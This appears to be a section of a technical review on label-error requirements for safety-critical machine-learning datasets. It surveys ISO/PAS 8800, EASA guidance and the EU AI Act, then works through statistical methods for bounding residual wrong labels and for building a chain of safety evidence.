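*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the specification's data requirements. Developers must define a life cycle for each dataset, analyse how its shortcomings could cause harm, and trace every data requirement to a safety requirement. None of the requirements it summarises sets a maximum share of wrong labels.

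Hawkins then applies the specification to a road-sign detector. An analysis of the whole vehicle determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. This limit leads to a requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres. One of the data requirements is that every bounding box contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. To meet it, the developers train their annotators and inspect a random sample of the boxes. Hawkins gives neither the size of the sample nor the number of bad boxes that would make the dataset fail, so there is no numerical target for the labels.

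The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules. Its main guidance, Issue 2 of a Concept Paper, dates from March 2024. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and opened a proposed Issue 03 for ten weeks of comments in June 2026. In a summary for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists controls on labelling among the evidence an applicant should provide, but gives no error limit. It also advises that a software tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a label check needs much stronger evidence if the builders accept every unflagged label without looking at it.

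EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, shows how hard it is to turn such guidance into measurements. Airbus Protect and two partners tested ways to assess whether data are complete and representative, using tasks such as spotting dents and lightning damage on aircraft. They identified more than 15 factors that influence these two properties, but no method they tested could isolate even a subset of them, and every method still required expert analysis. The project's target of 95% accuracy in detecting damage applies to the model, not to its labels.

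The EU's AI Act has legal force but is no more specific. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's summary on the same page shortens this to "free of errors", but the summary is not binding. The full wording leaves room for some wrong labels if builders can show they did what was possible. Article 10 also requires suitable practices for labelling and cleaning the data and for identifying gaps in it.

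These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them and changed how they apply to some products.

| Use | How the Act's data rules apply | When |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk medical devices | Directly, unless the Commission limits them where device law protects people equally well | 2 August 2028 |
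| Machinery | Through new requirements in the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Through future rules for each sector | No date set |

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten shared principles for medical devices. Under these principles, reference data should be based on the best available methods and test data should be independent of the training data, again with no numerical limit.

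Technical standards may eventually fill the gap. A European standard on the quality and governance of datasets is still in development, according to a non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's agency for AI supervision. The delay in such standards was one reason for postponing the Act's duties. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 180 people who work with data in the EU, points out that the law leaves practitioners with open questions about how to apply it.

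### Setting a limit for one project

Without an official limit, each project has to choose its own. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, suggest that developers do this at the planning stage, when they set criteria for label accuracy and for the model. Their proposal covers only aircraft software whose failure would have minor effects. It scores the development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management processes, then takes a weighted average of the scores. An average of 90 out of 100 earns the top rating, "optimal assurance".

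An average is a poor way to enforce a limit on wrong labels. If the four processes have equal weight, a project that scores 60 on development, which includes building the dataset, and 100 on the other three would still average 90. A builder should make the limit a separate pass-or-fail requirement for the dataset.

In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025, revised April 2026), Abbaspour, Patil and three fellow engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm propose requirements of this pass-or-fail kind. They start from the properties a dataset should have under ISO/PAS 8800, such as accuracy, completeness and independence, and turn these into measurable requirements, two of which they demonstrate.

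| Requirement | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 images, all annotated | 11,000 images, all annotated | 11,000 images, 9,500 annotated |
| Annotated pedestrians at most 70% hidden | 70.0% hidden | 70.1% hidden |

Neither requirement tests whether the class labels are right. A dataset of 11,000 images in which every pedestrian was labelled "background" would meet the first. An image also fails the second if its recorded percentage is wrong, but the paper does not show how a reviewer would discover the error. The second requirement may also lower recall if builders apply it to a pedestrian detector's training data, because it excludes people who are almost completely hidden, and removing hidden people has lowered recall before.

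The test cases are illustrations, and the paper reports no audit of a real dataset. Much of the rest is advice. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four established hazard analysis methods and suggest adding simulated scenes in which a detector might mistake a shadow for an obstacle. They also outline an automatic annotation check that uses general-purpose image models, but don't report its precision or recall.

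Their review of published driving datasets is more informative. They looked for documented evidence of each property and found that KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, three of the best-known collections, were published without a quantified audit of their labels. The relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues now provides one for KITTI, and it found far more objects missing from the labels than a user could have guessed from the original documentation.

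### Estimating how many wrong labels remain

A builder can estimate how many errors remain by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged labels. Suppose a check flags 5,000 of 100,000 examples, and reviewers find four wrong labels in a random sample of 1,000 from the other 95,000. The estimated error rate among the unflagged labels is 0.4%, or 380 wrong labels.

Another sample of 1,000 might have contained two errors or seven, so the estimate needs a margin. The upper limit is the error rate p at which a sample would contain four errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

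Σ C(1000, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing over i from 0 to 4

C(1000, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from 1,000. The solution is p = 1.02%, or about 970 wrong labels. The same calculation for the lower limit gives about 100 wrong labels, which completes the 95% confidence interval. A safety argument should use 970 because it is the most cautious number in that interval.

Finding no errors in a sample only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 labels is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% it is 4.9%, so a clean sample of 300 shows, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. Among 95,000 labels, that could still mean more than 900 errors. (This limit allows a 5% chance of being wrong in one direction, whereas the limit of 970 allowed 2.5% in each.) The upper limit after a clean sample of n labels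 is roughly 3/n, so to show that fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers would have to examine about 3,000 and find no errors.

The calculation holds only if the builders choose the sample beforehand and report the result whatever it is. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the builders draw ten samples of 300, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be clean, and reporting only that one would be misleading. With video, ten clips of 100 frames are quicker to review than 1,000 frames from across the dataset, but one mistake may recur throughout a clip, so applying the formula to all 1,000 frames would greatly overstate the evidence.

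The flagged examples can also still contain errors after review. If 2,000 of the 5,000 flagged labels were wrong and the reviewers mistakenly confirmed 20% of those, 400 wrong labels would remain. Adding the estimated 380 in the unflagged part would give a residual error rate of about 780 in 100,000, or 0.78%. A second group of reviewers can estimate how many errors remain among the flagged examples by checking a random sample of the first group's decisions.

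### Separate samples for hazardous groups

A random sample contains few examples of rare groups. If 4,000 of the 95,000 unflagged examples show people on scooters and 200 show wheelchair users, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 42 scooter riders and two wheelchair users. Two examples are too few to show that one in 20 wheelchair users is mislabelled.

Sampling each group separately solves this. Reviewers might examine 300 examples of scooter riders, all 200 of wheelchair users and 600 of the rest, which is only 100 more in total than before.

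| Group | Unflagged | Reviewed | Wrong | Estimated errors | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter riders | 4,000 | 300 | 18 | 240 | 370 |
| Wheelchair users | 200 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 90,800 | 600 | 1 | 151 | 840 |

The estimates add up to about 400 errors, close to the 380 from the single sample. But the separate samples show that 6% of scooter riders have wrong labels, compared with about 0.2% of everyone else. A builder who knew only the overall rate of 0.4% would have no reason to recheck the scooter riders' labels.

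This method requires a way to find the members of each group without relying on their recorded labels. If the builders search for scooter riders by label, they will miss the riders whom annotators labelled "vehicle". They could instead run an image search and quickly check the results, or use notes that the drivers made when they recorded the scenes.

### Correcting for reviewers who miss errors

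So far the calculations have assumed that reviewers recognise every wrong label. Suppose they recognise a share r of the wrong labels and mistakenly reject a share f of the right ones. If e is the true error rate, then

observed rate = r × e + f × (1 − e), so e = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

Builders can measure r by mixing examples with known wrong labels into the sample without telling the reviewers. In Guo's study of AI judges, the volunteer recognised ten of 14 such labels, or 71%. If r is 71% and f is 0, the estimate from four errors in 1,000 rises from 380 wrong labels among the 95,000 to about 530, and the upper limit rises from 970 to about 1,360. Fourteen test cases are too few for a precise correction. The 95% interval for r runs from 42% to 92%, and at 42% the estimate would be about 900. The known errors should resemble those annotators make, because reviewers will recognise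 obvious mistakes more often.

Mistaken rejections have a large effect when errors are rare. If reviewers reject 0.3% of correct labels, then about three of the four errors they reported in 1,000 labels are probably not errors, and the estimate drops to about 130. A panel of experts can quickly re-examine the four rejected labels.

### When two reviews can estimate what both missed

Builders can also compare two reviews of the same examples. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

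Suppose one reviewer finds 60 wrong labels, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The first reviewer has found 40 of the second's 50 errors, which suggests a recall of 80%. If 60 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 75:

estimated total = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The two reviewers have found 70 different errors between them, so about five remain.

The estimate is valid only if the reviewers work without seeing each other's answers and neither is more likely to find an error that the other has found. The second condition fails when some errors are easier to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. Suppose there are 100 errors, half of them easy and half hard, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 50, and they have 41 in common, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41 = 61. Together they have found 59 different errors,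 so they would conclude that two remain, when in fact 41 do.

Builders can reduce this problem by separating easy images from hard ones and estimating the errors in each group. They can also give the reviewers different information, such as the camera image for one and the LiDAR recording for the other. Neither method reveals an error that both reviewers would make because they follow the same mistaken rule. Since shared difficulty makes the estimated total too low, a capture-recapture estimate is more useful as a warning that many errors remain than as proof that few do.

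### Why few wrong labels do not guarantee few failures

A classifier can fail on more than 1% of the cases it meets even if its builders have shown that at most 1% of its training labels are wrong. The earlier experiments with digits and birds showed that the harm depends heavily on which examples are mislabelled. Even with perfect labels, a model can fail because it relies on a misleading cue or because its training data lacked a certain kind of case.

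The mix of cases in use may also differ from the mix in the dataset. If scooter riders are 0.5% of the test images and the classifier misses half of them, those misses add 0.25 percentage points to its failure rate. In a district where scooter riders make up 10% of road users, the same miss rate would add 5 percentage points.

Wrong labels in the test set, by contrast, do have a calculable effect. If a classifier gives the wrong answer, either its answer differs from the recorded label or that label is itself wrong. Therefore

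true failure rate ≤ disagreement with the test labels + error rate of the test labels

If 0.4% of the test labels are wrong and a classifier disagrees with 0.5% of all the test labels, its true failure rate on the test images is between 0.1% and 0.9%. Even if it agreed with every label, the test would show only that it fails on at most 0.4% of the images. The test could not show that the classifier meets a requirement of at most one failure in 1,000, no matter how many images the builders added with labels of the same quality. Re-examining the disagreements helps, but it cannot reveal cases where the classifier and the annotators made the same mistake.

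A safety argument also can't treat the classifier's failure rate as the vehicle's. Hawkins's detector must recognise a stop sign in 95% of frames. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign in ten frames in a row would be about one in ten trillion. But if low sun or an overhanging branch made the detector miss the same sign in every frame, the vehicle could miss 5% of all stop signs. The builders have to measure how misses cluster before they can use the per-frame rate to estimate how often the vehicle will miss a sign.

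### A chain of evidence

A defensible argument makes several limited claims and supports each with its own evidence.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written labelling rules, including decisions on unclear cases | Reviewers can decide whether a label is right | Whether the rules themselves are safe |
| Checks with recall measured on the builders' own data | The checks find a known share of certain kinds of error | Errors that recur throughout the data |
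| Random samples of unflagged labels, with separate samples for hazardous groups | The number of wrong labels is below a stated limit | Errors that the reviewers also make |
| A record of every removal and changed label, by group | Cleaning did not remove the rare cases | Cases that nobody collected |
| An independently labelled test set | The classifier's failure rate is below a stated limit in the tested conditions | Conditions outside the test |

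The labelling rules come first because they define what counts as an error. For example, the builders might claim with 95% confidence that no more than 1,360 of the 95,000 unflagged labels break version 3 of the rules, assuming that reviewers recognise 71% of wrong labels. An assessor can challenge each part of this claim, by asking for a larger test of the reviewers or by disputing the rule on scooters. An assessor could test the claim that the data are "free of errors" only by looking for errors.

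The record of removals should state what was wrong with each example, who decided, and which group it belonged to. If the builders keep the removed files, an assessor can check a sample to see how many were correct but unusual. In Hawkins's example, the developers train a detector for British roads on about 52,000 images from Germany and remove the signs that do not occur in Britain. A record would document that decision and prompt an assessor to ask about British signs that do not occur in Germany, which removing images cannot supply.

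Hawkins recommends that people who took no part in the development create the test set. They deliberately include difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. This test set is good for finding weaknesses, but its average failure rate does not estimate the rate on ordinary roads unless the builders weight each condition by how often it occurs. Bringing in new people is also not enough if they label doubtful cases by the old rules. Those labels need another source, such as a biopsy or a second sensor.

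This evidence applies to only one version of the dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how carmakers continually collect a deployed model's mistakes, send them for relabelling, and retrain. If the builders add 20,000 images this way, they need to sample those images separately, because the old sample gives no evidence about their labels. Retraining can also change the classifier's answers on images that nobody touched, so the builders have to run the whole test set again.
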